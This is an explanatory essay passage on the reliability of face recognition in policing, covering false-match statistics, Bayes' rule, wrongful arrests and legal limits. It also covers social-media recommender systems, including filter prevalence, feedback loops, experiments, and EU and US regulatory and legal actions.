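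With both Face ID and Apple's fingerprint reader, Touch ID, the chance of a false match grows in proportion to the number of stored records, because the software makes more comparisons. Apple's limit for Face ID rises to one in 500,000 when an owner enrols a second appearance. Its limit for Touch ID is one in 50,000 for one finger and one in 10,000 for five.

An iPhone with Face ID requires a passcode after five failed attempts, after a restart, or if the owner hasn't unlocked it for 48 hours. The limit on attempts matters most if several people try the phone. One stranger's later attempts add little to the first, because the same face gives a similar vector each time, but five different strangers would have up to a five in a million chance between them. The passcode also lets Apple set a strict threshold, because an owner whom Face ID rejects can enter it and lose only a few seconds.

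### Searching a list

To search a list, many systems compare the new face with every face on it. Suppose the list has N people, the new face belongs to none of them, and the comparisons are independent and have the same false match rate. The earlier formula for at least one failure then gives

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the result is close to N × FMR. NIST gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert. With 10,000 honest visitors a day, the casino would get five false alerts a day, which the staff could check by hand.

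London's Metropolitan Police puts cameras in busy streets and compares passers-by with a watchlist. Its deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has 21 entries for January 2026, with watchlists of about 16,800 to 17,900 people. With 16,800 people and a false match rate of one in a million, the formula predicts false alerts for 1 − 0.999999¹⁶⁸⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, of passers-by. The cameras scanned an estimated 306,651 faces that month, which at that rate would have produced more than 5,000 false alerts. The police recorded 200 alerts, two of them false.

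The log for 6 January to 16 October records a total of 17 confirmed false alerts in about 4.6 million faces, or one in 270,000. With about 18,000 people on the watchlist, the formula implies a false match rate of roughly one in five billion per comparison. That figure is only a rough guide, because NIST cautions that the formula fails for some search algorithms. Some of these algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores in the search, and others use an index to avoid comparing the new face with the whole list. For some algorithms, the rate of false alerts hardly changes as the list grows.

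A threshold strict enough for this must also make the system miss some people on the watchlist. The log doesn't record these misses, so nobody knows how many there were. To find out, testers have to put volunteers on a list and send them past the cameras.

### What an alert is worth

The chance that an alert sent to a police officer is right depends on the false alert rate and on the base rate, which here is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

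Let b be the base rate, h the chance that the system flags a person who is on the list, and f the chance that it flags a person who is not. Out of n passers-by, n × b are on the list, and the system flags n × b × h of them. The other n × (1 − b) are not on the list, and it flags n × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts, n cancels out:

share of alerts that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

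This is Bayes' rule. Each row of the table applies it to the same system and a different crowd. The system flags 90% of the people on its list and one in 300,000 of everyone else.

| Share of passers-by on the list | Correct alerts in 10 million faces | False alerts in 10 million faces | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 33 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 33 | 96% |
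| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 33 | 73% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 33 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 33 | 3% |

In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, the Metropolitan Police (2025) reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a trial at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. Police in Western Australia reported that eight of 209 alerts were incorrect in a trial with more than 905,000 scans, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review.

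| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 310,000 | 99.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | 4.6 million | about 2,900 | 17 | 270,000 | 99.4% |
| British Transport Police pilot | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 330,000 | 0% |
| Western Australia trial, 2026 | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 113,000 | 96% |

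The Met and the British Transport Police had nearly the same rate of false alerts per face. But almost all the Met's alerts on London's streets were correct, while the station cameras produced only one alert, which was false. At the Met's 2026 rate of correct alerts, the station cameras would have produced about 200 such alerts. Either very few people on the list walked through the stations, or the cameras missed those who did, and the published counts don't show which. One false alert is also too few to estimate the rate at the stations reliably, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

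Western Australia's system raised false alerts more than twice as often per face as London's, but 96% of its alerts were correct. An officer there would have more reason to trust an alert than an officer in the station pilot, even though the station cameras had a lower false alert rate.

The Met's figures are somewhat uncertain because it classes about 50 alerts in its 2026 log as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were false, about 98% of the alerts would have been right. The share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the South West Londoner.

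A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. In January 2026, 112 of the Met's 200 alerts ended in an arrest, 23 in some other outcome and 65 in no action. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, quoted in BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist also includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are keeping to their conditions. Bayes' rule gives only the chance that a flagged person is on the list, not whether they should be on it.

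Live facial recognition falsely flagged 10 people in London in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police. The force reported that officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested none. In February 2024, however, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest even though he showed them several identity documents, the South West Londoner reported. Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the force to court and lost. The force said in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the court had found its policy lawful and its safeguards clear and effective.

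### Accuracy on good photographs

The best face recognition algorithms rarely miss a person when the photographs are good. In 2018, NIST found that the most accurate algorithms had error rates below 0.2% when searching galleries of 12 million people. By 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found and raised a false alert in 0.1% of searches for people who were not in the gallery, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

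That setting would be far too loose for a street camera. If 0.1% of passers-by had set off false alerts, the Met would have had about 300 false alerts in January 2026. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the algorithm would then miss more than 0.15% of true matches.

The newest results come mostly from the companies themselves. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million people. It said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but gave no error rates. Algorithms on the market also vary widely in quality. NIST's test of one-to-one comparison covers more than 350 of them. One that ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's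 *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Poor photographs are still harder to match. In the 2018 tests, at least 10% of the images were old or of low quality. The algorithms often found the right person for these images, but the correct matches scored no higher than false ones, so a human had to decide. A still from a shop's security camera can easily be worse than any photograph in such a test.

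### Differences by age, sex and race

Error rates also depend on whose face it is, and the two kinds of error have different causes. False non-matches come largely from bad photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera that nobody has adjusted for a very tall or short person. False matches occur even with excellent photographs. If a group is rare in the training data, the model may learn to distinguish its members less well, so two strangers from that group get a higher similarity score than two strangers from another.

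Demographic groups differ much more in their rates of false matches than in their rates of misses. NIST finds that false matches are generally more common among women, the old and the very young, and people from Africa and Asia, though some algorithms are exceptions. It has no data on race for this purpose and uses region of birth instead. For one algorithm, testers set a single threshold that gave an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000. At that threshold, the rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Each comparison was between two people of the same sex, age group and country, who are harder to tell apart than two people picked at random.

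The rate of false alerts in a search also depends on who is in the gallery being searched. NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people and found that one algorithm raised false alerts about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. This was partly because the gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, so each search for one had more chances of a false match. After adjusting for this, the rate was still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women, so a police force can avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully. NIST also advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alert rate, which makes the system stricter for everyone and increases misses.

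The Met's results in London are harder to interpret. BBC News reported that eight of the 10 people whom the force's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on the ethnic make-up of the people who walked past the cameras. If every passer-by had the same chance of a false alert and 20% of them were black, the chance that at least eight of the 10 people falsely flagged would be black is about one in 13,000. If 40% were black, it is about 1.2%, and if half were, about 5.5%. Statisticians commonly call a result significant when that chance is below 5%, so on this simple test the imbalance is significant unless about half or more of the people scanned were black. The Met often deploys its cameras in areas with large black populations,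 but these 10 cases can't settle the question without data on who was scanned.

Even a significant result wouldn't prove that the model is worse at telling black people apart, because the makeup of the watchlist could also produce it. NIST found that false matches between people of different sexes or regions are generally at least ten times rarer than those within the same group. If false matches occurred only within groups, at the same rate in each, and one group made up 40% of passers-by and 60% of the watchlist, its false alerts would be proportional to 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Those for everyone else would be proportional to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so 40% of the crowd would get half of the false alerts. The burden on that group would be the same whether the model or the watchlist caused it.

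The evidence on the model itself is better. According to the Metropolitan Police, the National Physical Laboratory tested the system and found it accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses (at least 0.6, typically 0.64). That result applies to this software at those settings, so a force using different software can't rely on it.

### How a search result becomes an arrest

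In the known wrongful arrests in the United States, police had a picture of an unknown suspect and used face recognition to search a database of photographs for a name. In Britain, police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to government figures cited by Eurasia Review.

Historically, police have run these searches without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the 20 most similar faces, however low their scores. NIST points out that if the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is a false positive, so the false alert rate for such searches is 100%. The system always returns a top candidate, so the chance that this person is the suspect is

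e × r,

where e is the chance that the suspect is in the database at all and r is the chance that the system ranks them first if they are. If e is 50% and r is 95%, the top candidate is the wrong person more than half the time, even with an excellent algorithm. A larger database raises e, but it also contains more innocent people who look like the suspect.

A Florida case shows how investigators can build on such a result. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Dillon, a Fort Myers man whom police arrested over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the opposite coast of the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the case, which a court has yet to test.

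- Police ran a search with a low-quality picture of the suspect, and it led them to Dillon.
- A search of a licence plate database indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county on the days around the incident.
- The suspect was supposedly a regular customer at the restaurant, which made little sense for someone who lived in Fort Myers.
- Dillon firmly denied any involvement, and he had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.
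- An officer applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate any of this, including the poor quality of the picture.

If the allegations are true, investigators had several chances to catch the error. The plate search was especially useful because it did not depend on Dillon's face. The magistrate was another possible check, but could weigh only the evidence in the application.

A photo lineup is often not an independent check on a face recognition match. Police show a witness the suspect's photograph among several others and ask whether the culprit is there. If face recognition chose the suspect, the lineup contains someone selected from perhaps millions of people for looking like the culprit. Eurasia Review explains that a witness who then picks the lookalike has not provided a second, independent reason for suspicion.

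An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is one of six people in a lineup, and wrongly picks someone half the time when he is absent. If detectives found an innocent suspect through a tip and he resembles the culprit no more than the other people in the lineup do, the witness will pick him one sixth of that half, or about 8% of the time. A pick is then about seven times as likely if the suspect is guilty (60% against 8%). If detectives put the chance of guilt at 10% before the lineup, a pick raises it to about 44% by Bayes' rule.

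Now suppose a face search chose the suspect, and the witness would pick this lookalike 45% of the time even if he were innocent. A pick is then only 1.3 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so it raises the probability of guilt from 10% to just 13%. The witness may be equally confident in both cases, and a court that doesn't know about the search would have no reason to treat them differently.

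Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant, because a face search had wrongly linked her to bank fraud in that state, which she said she had never visited. Her lawyers say she spent six months in jail. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Eurasia Review reports that in April 2026 the ACLU described hers as the fourteenth publicly known case in the United States of police wrongly arresting someone after relying on an incorrect face recognition result.

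Fourteen is a minimum, since police may not tell defendants that they used the software, and people who plead guilty or whose cases quietly end may never find out. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many searches American police ran and how many arrests followed. The harm in these cases can be severe, but false alerts can be rare in a different use, as the London figures show. Officers in London can compare the person in front of them with a named person on the list and ask for identification on the spot. A detective with an unknown suspect has no name to check against, so an error can last until somebody looks for an alibi.

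### Limits on what police can do with a match

Several American courts and authorities have limited the weight given to a face recognition match. In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, police obtained a search warrant using a match from Clearview AI, which states in its terms that its results are inadmissible in court. In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which alone is not enough to justify a search, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He excluded the evidence police had found with the warrant, and prosecutors appealed, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

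A policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet treats a face recognition match as an investigative lead, which neither identifies a person nor justifies an arrest or a search warrant. Western Australia's police likewise tell officers that a live alert alone gives them no power to arrest.

These rules require other evidence, but a careless detective could try to satisfy them with a lineup tainted by the match. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after an incorrect match, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed to stricter procedures that rule this out. Detectives may not base a lineup on a match alone, and a match plus the resulting lineup isn't enough to seek an arrest warrant. They must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

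A defendant can challenge a match only if the defence knows about it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in *State v. Miles* that the state must disclose any use of face recognition in its investigation and explain how it used it, according to *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026). With the original picture and the list of candidates, a defence lawyer could ask how good the picture was, how many other people the system returned, and whether the witness chose from a lineup built around a lookalike.

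## Recommender systems on social media

The failures of a recommender system are harder to count than those of a face search, and people disagree about whether some of them are failures at all. A wrongful arrest based on a mistaken face match is one event with one victim, who can usually explain what went wrong. Someone who scrolls past a bad recommendation may never think of it again, and if a month of such recommendations harms them, no single video is clearly the cause.

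A feed can do harm in three ways. The software can malfunction and show content its developers meant to block. It can run normally while its filter misses some prohibited posts. Or every part can work as intended, and the feed can still be bad for the user.

### How a feed chooses what to show

No platform can run its best model on every post for every user, so fast, simple models first make a shortlist. They pick recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that people with similar habits have liked. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), by engineers at the platform now called X, describes cutting hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates. The whole process ran about five billion times a day.

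A larger model then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. It estimates separate probabilities for a like, a reply, a repost and so on, and the software combines them into a score. With p for each probability and w for the weight the company gives that response,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. X has since rebuilt its system, but the old weights are useful for seeing how such a formula behaves. Here are two invented posts:

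| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.13 |
| Provocative claim | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0.43 |

The claim ranks well above the photograph, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. The same code gave a weight of −369 to the user reporting the post. If the claim has a 0.1% chance of being reported, its score drops by 0.37 to 0.06, and it ranks below the photograph. But if the model underestimates that chance as 0.05%, the claim scores 0.25 and stays on top, so an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to reverse the order.

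Classifiers, models that sort posts into categories, check posts for prohibited content such as graphic violence or nudity. Some run when a user uploads a post and others just before the feed appears. The platform may delete a post that scores above a certain threshold, and keep a less certain case out of recommendations or send it to a human reviewer. Other rules add variety, for instance by limiting consecutive posts from one account.

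Finally, the system records what the user watched, liked or skipped, and uses those records for later predictions. A recommender system thus partly creates its own future data, unlike a face recognition model, which does not influence whose face it will get next. It also collects no responses to posts it never showed. If the model underestimates how much someone would enjoy astronomy, the feed contains little astronomy, and the new data contain few examples that could correct the mistake.

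### The Instagram error of February 2025

In late February 2025, Instagram users in several countries saw one violent video after another in Reels, the app's feed of short videos. Reporters at the broadcaster CNBC saw videos that appeared to show dead bodies, graphic injuries and assaults. Some users complained that they were shown violent videos even though they had set Instagram's sensitive content control to its strictest level.

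Meta apologised on 27 February and said it had fixed an error that had caused some users to see videos that "should not have been recommended". In its statement, Meta did not explain which part of the system had failed, what had triggered the error, or how many people had seen the videos.

The videos CNBC saw carried a "sensitive content" label, so classifiers or reviewers had apparently recognised at least those videos as sensitive. The error therefore probably came later, when the system should have used the label to keep them out of the feed. That would also explain why the strictest setting did not help. If that setting relies on the same step as the ordinary filter, a fault there disables both, which is a common-cause failure.

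A malfunction of this kind is at least easy to notice. Users saw it at once, everyone agreed that the feeds were wrong, and engineers could fix the fault for all users within about a day.

### What the filter misses

Even a filter that works as intended misses some prohibited posts and removes some innocent ones. As with a face recognition threshold, adjusting it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then removes 950 prohibited posts and 999 innocent ones, and misses 50 prohibited posts. More than half of the removals are mistakes, even though the filter classifies about 99.9% of all posts correctly.

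A company can wrongly remove fewer posts if it accepts missing more violations. Meta announced such a change in January 2025. It said its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and that it would act on less severe violations only after a user reported them.

The number of missed posts is a poor measure of the harm, because the ranking model decides how far each one travels. If 49 of the 50 missed posts get 100 views each and the last gets a million, that one post accounts for 99.5% of the views. Platforms therefore measure prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of prohibited content:

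prevalence = views of prohibited content / all views.

On a platform with 10 billion views a day, a prevalence of 0.05% means 5 million views of prohibited content every day. If the platform has 100 million users who each see 100 posts a day, and the prohibited views are spread evenly, each user sees one such post every 20 days. But the prevalence would be the same if one million users saw five a day and the other 99 million saw none.

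Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label the posts in a sample of views. In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, it put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at about 0.09%, or 900,000 of every billion views, up from 0.06–0.07% in the previous quarter. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the increase in violent content partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own work to reduce mistaken removals.

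Filters have also improved. YouTube reported in 2021 that 0.16–0.18% of views went to videos that broke its rules, down more than 70% from three years earlier, and attributed much of the drop to machine learning.

These figures depend on each company's own rules and reviewers. If a company permits something it used to prohibit, prevalence falls without any change in what people see. Meta allows some graphic videos with a warning label, so part of what people saw in the Reels error may not count as prohibited. A quarterly average can also make a single bad day hard to see. If prevalence were 0.05% on 89 days and 1% on the ninetieth, the average would be only 0.06%.

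### The feedback loop

Prevalence does not count videos that break no rule, however many of them one person sees. A video in which a teenager talks about feeling hopeless may be legal, sincere and even helpful. A feed made up mostly of such videos could be harmful, and a recommender system can produce one without a malfunction or a missed violation.

A toy model shows how. Suppose 2% of someone's feed is about sadness, and they spend 1.5 times as long on those videos as on others. After each round the system fills the next feed in proportion to the time the person spent on each topic. If s is the topic's share of the feed, then

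new share = 1.5s / (1.5s + (1 − s)).

This is the same as multiplying the topic's odds, s / (1 − s), by 1.5. The odds start at 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. After ten rounds they are 0.0204 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 1.18, which corresponds to a share of 54%.

| Rounds | Topic's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 15 | 90% |

A weaker preference slows the process but does not stop it. If the person spends only 1.1 times as long on the topic as on others, the topic takes 41 rounds to fill half the feed.

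The predictions in this example are correct, because the person does watch these videos for longer. A more accurate model would detect that sooner. The loop works the same way for any topic, so someone who spends longer on woodworking videos is shown more of them and is probably glad to see them.

The toy model leaves out a lot. People get bored, so the multiplier of 1.5 should shrink as a topic takes over. They also have competing interests, and a platform may run out of fresh videos on a narrow subject. Real systems also mix in other material on purpose. Suppose 10% of every feed comes from a fixed general mix in which the topic makes up 2%. The topic's share of the feed then levels off at about 71%, but at only about 17% if the general mix supplies 30% of the feed. Because the result depends so heavily on the size of the general mix, the toy model cannot predict what happens on a real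 platform.

### Evidence from test accounts and experiments

Amnesty International looked for such a loop on TikTok in *Driven into Darkness* (2023). With the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics, it set up more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts that had shown an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts that had shown no such interest. When researchers ran accounts by hand and rewatched sad videos, such material made up more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

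This is good evidence that the feed narrows in response to what an account watches, because the accounts differed mainly in that. It is weaker evidence about what happens to people, because a program follows its script for hours, whereas a teenager might get bored or laugh at something else. The researchers decided what counted as "potentially harmful", and they could not measure effects on mood because programs, not people, were using the accounts.

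To find out whether a feed changes its viewers, researchers have to alter the feeds of people chosen at random. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The participants installed a browser extension, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, and left the control groups' feeds in their usual order.

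Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers compare this to three years of change in the American population. Participants' reported anger and sadness also shifted.

Participants were randomly assigned to feeds, so the order of the posts must have caused the difference. But the difference was small, at two points in a hundred, and it's unclear how long it lasted. The experiment also measured adults' political feelings, so it can't show whether feeds make teenagers ill.

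*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that replaced the ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of users with chronological ones for three months in 2020. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed. This is compatible with the change in attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues found, because they changed the position of one kind of post, while turning off ranking changes many things at once, some for the worse. The Facebook result also suggests that ranking has some benefits that a chronological feed lacks.

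The closest large experiment on mental health had people leave the platforms altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who left for only one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

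An average that small could mean that the platforms hardly affect anyone, or that they greatly affect a few people. An improvement of three standard deviations in 2% of users, with no change in the rest, also averages 0.06. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which suggests the effect is somewhat concentrated, though that breakdown was exploratory. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else on the platform, such as messages from friends.

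Feeds narrow around what a user watches, and reordering them can change how people feel. How often this makes someone seriously ill is much less certain, partly because people who are already depressed may seek out depressing videos. Depression and watching such videos would then be correlated whichever came first.

### The European Commission's findings

Regulators have already acted, although that question remains open. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over the design of their feeds.

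In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as addictive features. The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding, in its risk assessment, signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and wanted TikTok to introduce effective breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt the recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

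The European Commission made similar accusations against Meta in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), it wanted Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". *Press-Release Governance* describes the legal basis for the findings as contestable.

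*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares platforms' own risk reports from 2023 to 2025. Meta did not list physical and mental wellbeing as a separate risk, arguing that such effects could arise in every area it assessed. TikTok had no category for excessive use in 2023 but added one for online wellbeing in 2024, after the Commission opened its investigation. TikTok's measures included a screen-time tool set by default to 60 minutes a day for minors.

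The findings of 6 November against TikTok went further because they concerned the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and considers it harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International says this closely matches her organisation's research (Dittmer, 2026, in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

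TikTok has a "not interested" button, but officials found that users who pressed it on a video about eating habits still got videos about diets and body image. Refreshing the feed interrupted the flow only briefly, according to UNN's *The EU has brought serious accusations against TikTok*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The toy model suggests one reason why a button might have so little effect. If one press halves the topic's odds, two more rounds multiply them by 2.25, leaving them higher than before the press.

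The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos, give more weight to users' stated preferences, and test its algorithm regularly, as Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports. Viewing time is an unreliable measure of what people want, since someone may watch an upsetting video without wanting another. But likes can also drive a feedback loop, so dropping viewing time would not necessarily end it.

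TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). The company can inspect the Commission's file and respond before any final decision. The Commission had not made one by mid-November. The largest possible fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

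Even a final decision would not measure the harm, because a company can break a duty to assess a risk whether the risk turns out to be large or small.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. The jury blamed them for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share was 70%. The jurors deliberated for nine days and split 10 to 2 on questions of negligence, the Daily Journal reported.

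The companies asked for a new trial, but their request was denied in June. They had relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post (Insurance Journal, 2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl replied that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of the content she saw there (The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta disagreed and said the plaintiffs were trying to get around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech.

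The verdict is limited as evidence about recommendations because the jury was instructed to ignore content. It concerns features that keep people on an app, whereas the Commission's November findings concern which videos the app repeats. The jury therefore could not decide whether being shown one sad video after another had harmed anybody.

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law, arguing that the company knew its apps were damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about adults sexually exploiting children on them. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land. In August a judge ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18,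 or about three hours a day, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). PBS noted that it is unresolved how well such measures would protect young people. Meta said it would appeal.

Most other cases have ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state and territory up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Of that sum, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The next test cases in Los Angeles also ended in settlements or withdrawn claims, the latest on 2 November. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that companies settle for many reasons, including to control costs and keep executives off the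 witness stand. The payments are therefore weak evidence of how often feeds cause harm, and thousands of lawsuits remain.

### Is a bad recommendation a safety matter?

The Commission's case against TikTok rests on the cumulative effect of dozens of videos on the same theme, all legal and perhaps harmless one at a time. Many people would reserve the word "safety" for things like brakes and aircraft, because a user can close an app and a dull or unpleasant video injures nobody. The Commission's officials accept this reasoning for a single recommendation, where it is nearly always right.

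Counting failures per view hides the effect of repeated exposure. The formula for expected failures, p × n, multiplies the probability of failure per view by the number of views, so it treats every view as equally risky. But fifty videos about self-harm can do more harm when one depressed teenager sees them all in an evening than when fifty people see one each. The relevant unit of exposure may be a vulnerable user's month on the platform.

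The possible harm includes death. In 2022, a London coroner found that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died from an act of self-harm in 2017. The coroner also found that algorithms had selected some of this content without her asking for it. Of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Her death meets even the National Academies committee's definition of harm, which counts only physical injury. One inquest can't show how common such cases are, and for most people most of the time a feed is not dangerous. But when hundreds of millions of people use a system, even a low rate of grave harm can mean many cases.

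### Unreliable, or aimed at the wrong goal?

Another objection is that a feed that keeps a depressed user watching by showing them depressing videos is doing exactly what its developers built it to do. On this view, the goal is wrong, and calling the system unreliable only confuses the issue.

In the Reels error, the system did something its developers had ruled out. A filter that misses a prohibited post has also made an error. But a feedback loop may involve no wrong output, so it does not fit the definition of a failure as an uncaught error. The loop is more like Leveson's gas tank, whose thick walls rarely burst but make the explosion worse when they do.

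But reliability means meeting a requirement that somebody has to set. The feed in the toy model is very reliable if the company requires it to hold attention, but it may fail every day to meet a legal requirement that the company also keep the risk to vulnerable users low. Part of the dispute between the Commission and the platforms is about which requirement applies, and nobody can determine that from test results alone.

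The distinction matters most when engineers choose a remedy. Better classifiers let fewer prohibited posts through, and more testing before release might prevent another Reels error. But predicting viewing time more accurately would make the loop faster, so developers who want to slow it have to change what the system optimises or limit the feed.

One alternative to ranking posts by engagement is to rank them by what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They showed users posts from their ranked and chronological feeds and asked which they preferred. The ranking by engagement favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers reranked the posts by users' stated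 preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but the new ranking risked showing people more posts from their own side.

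## Self-driving cars

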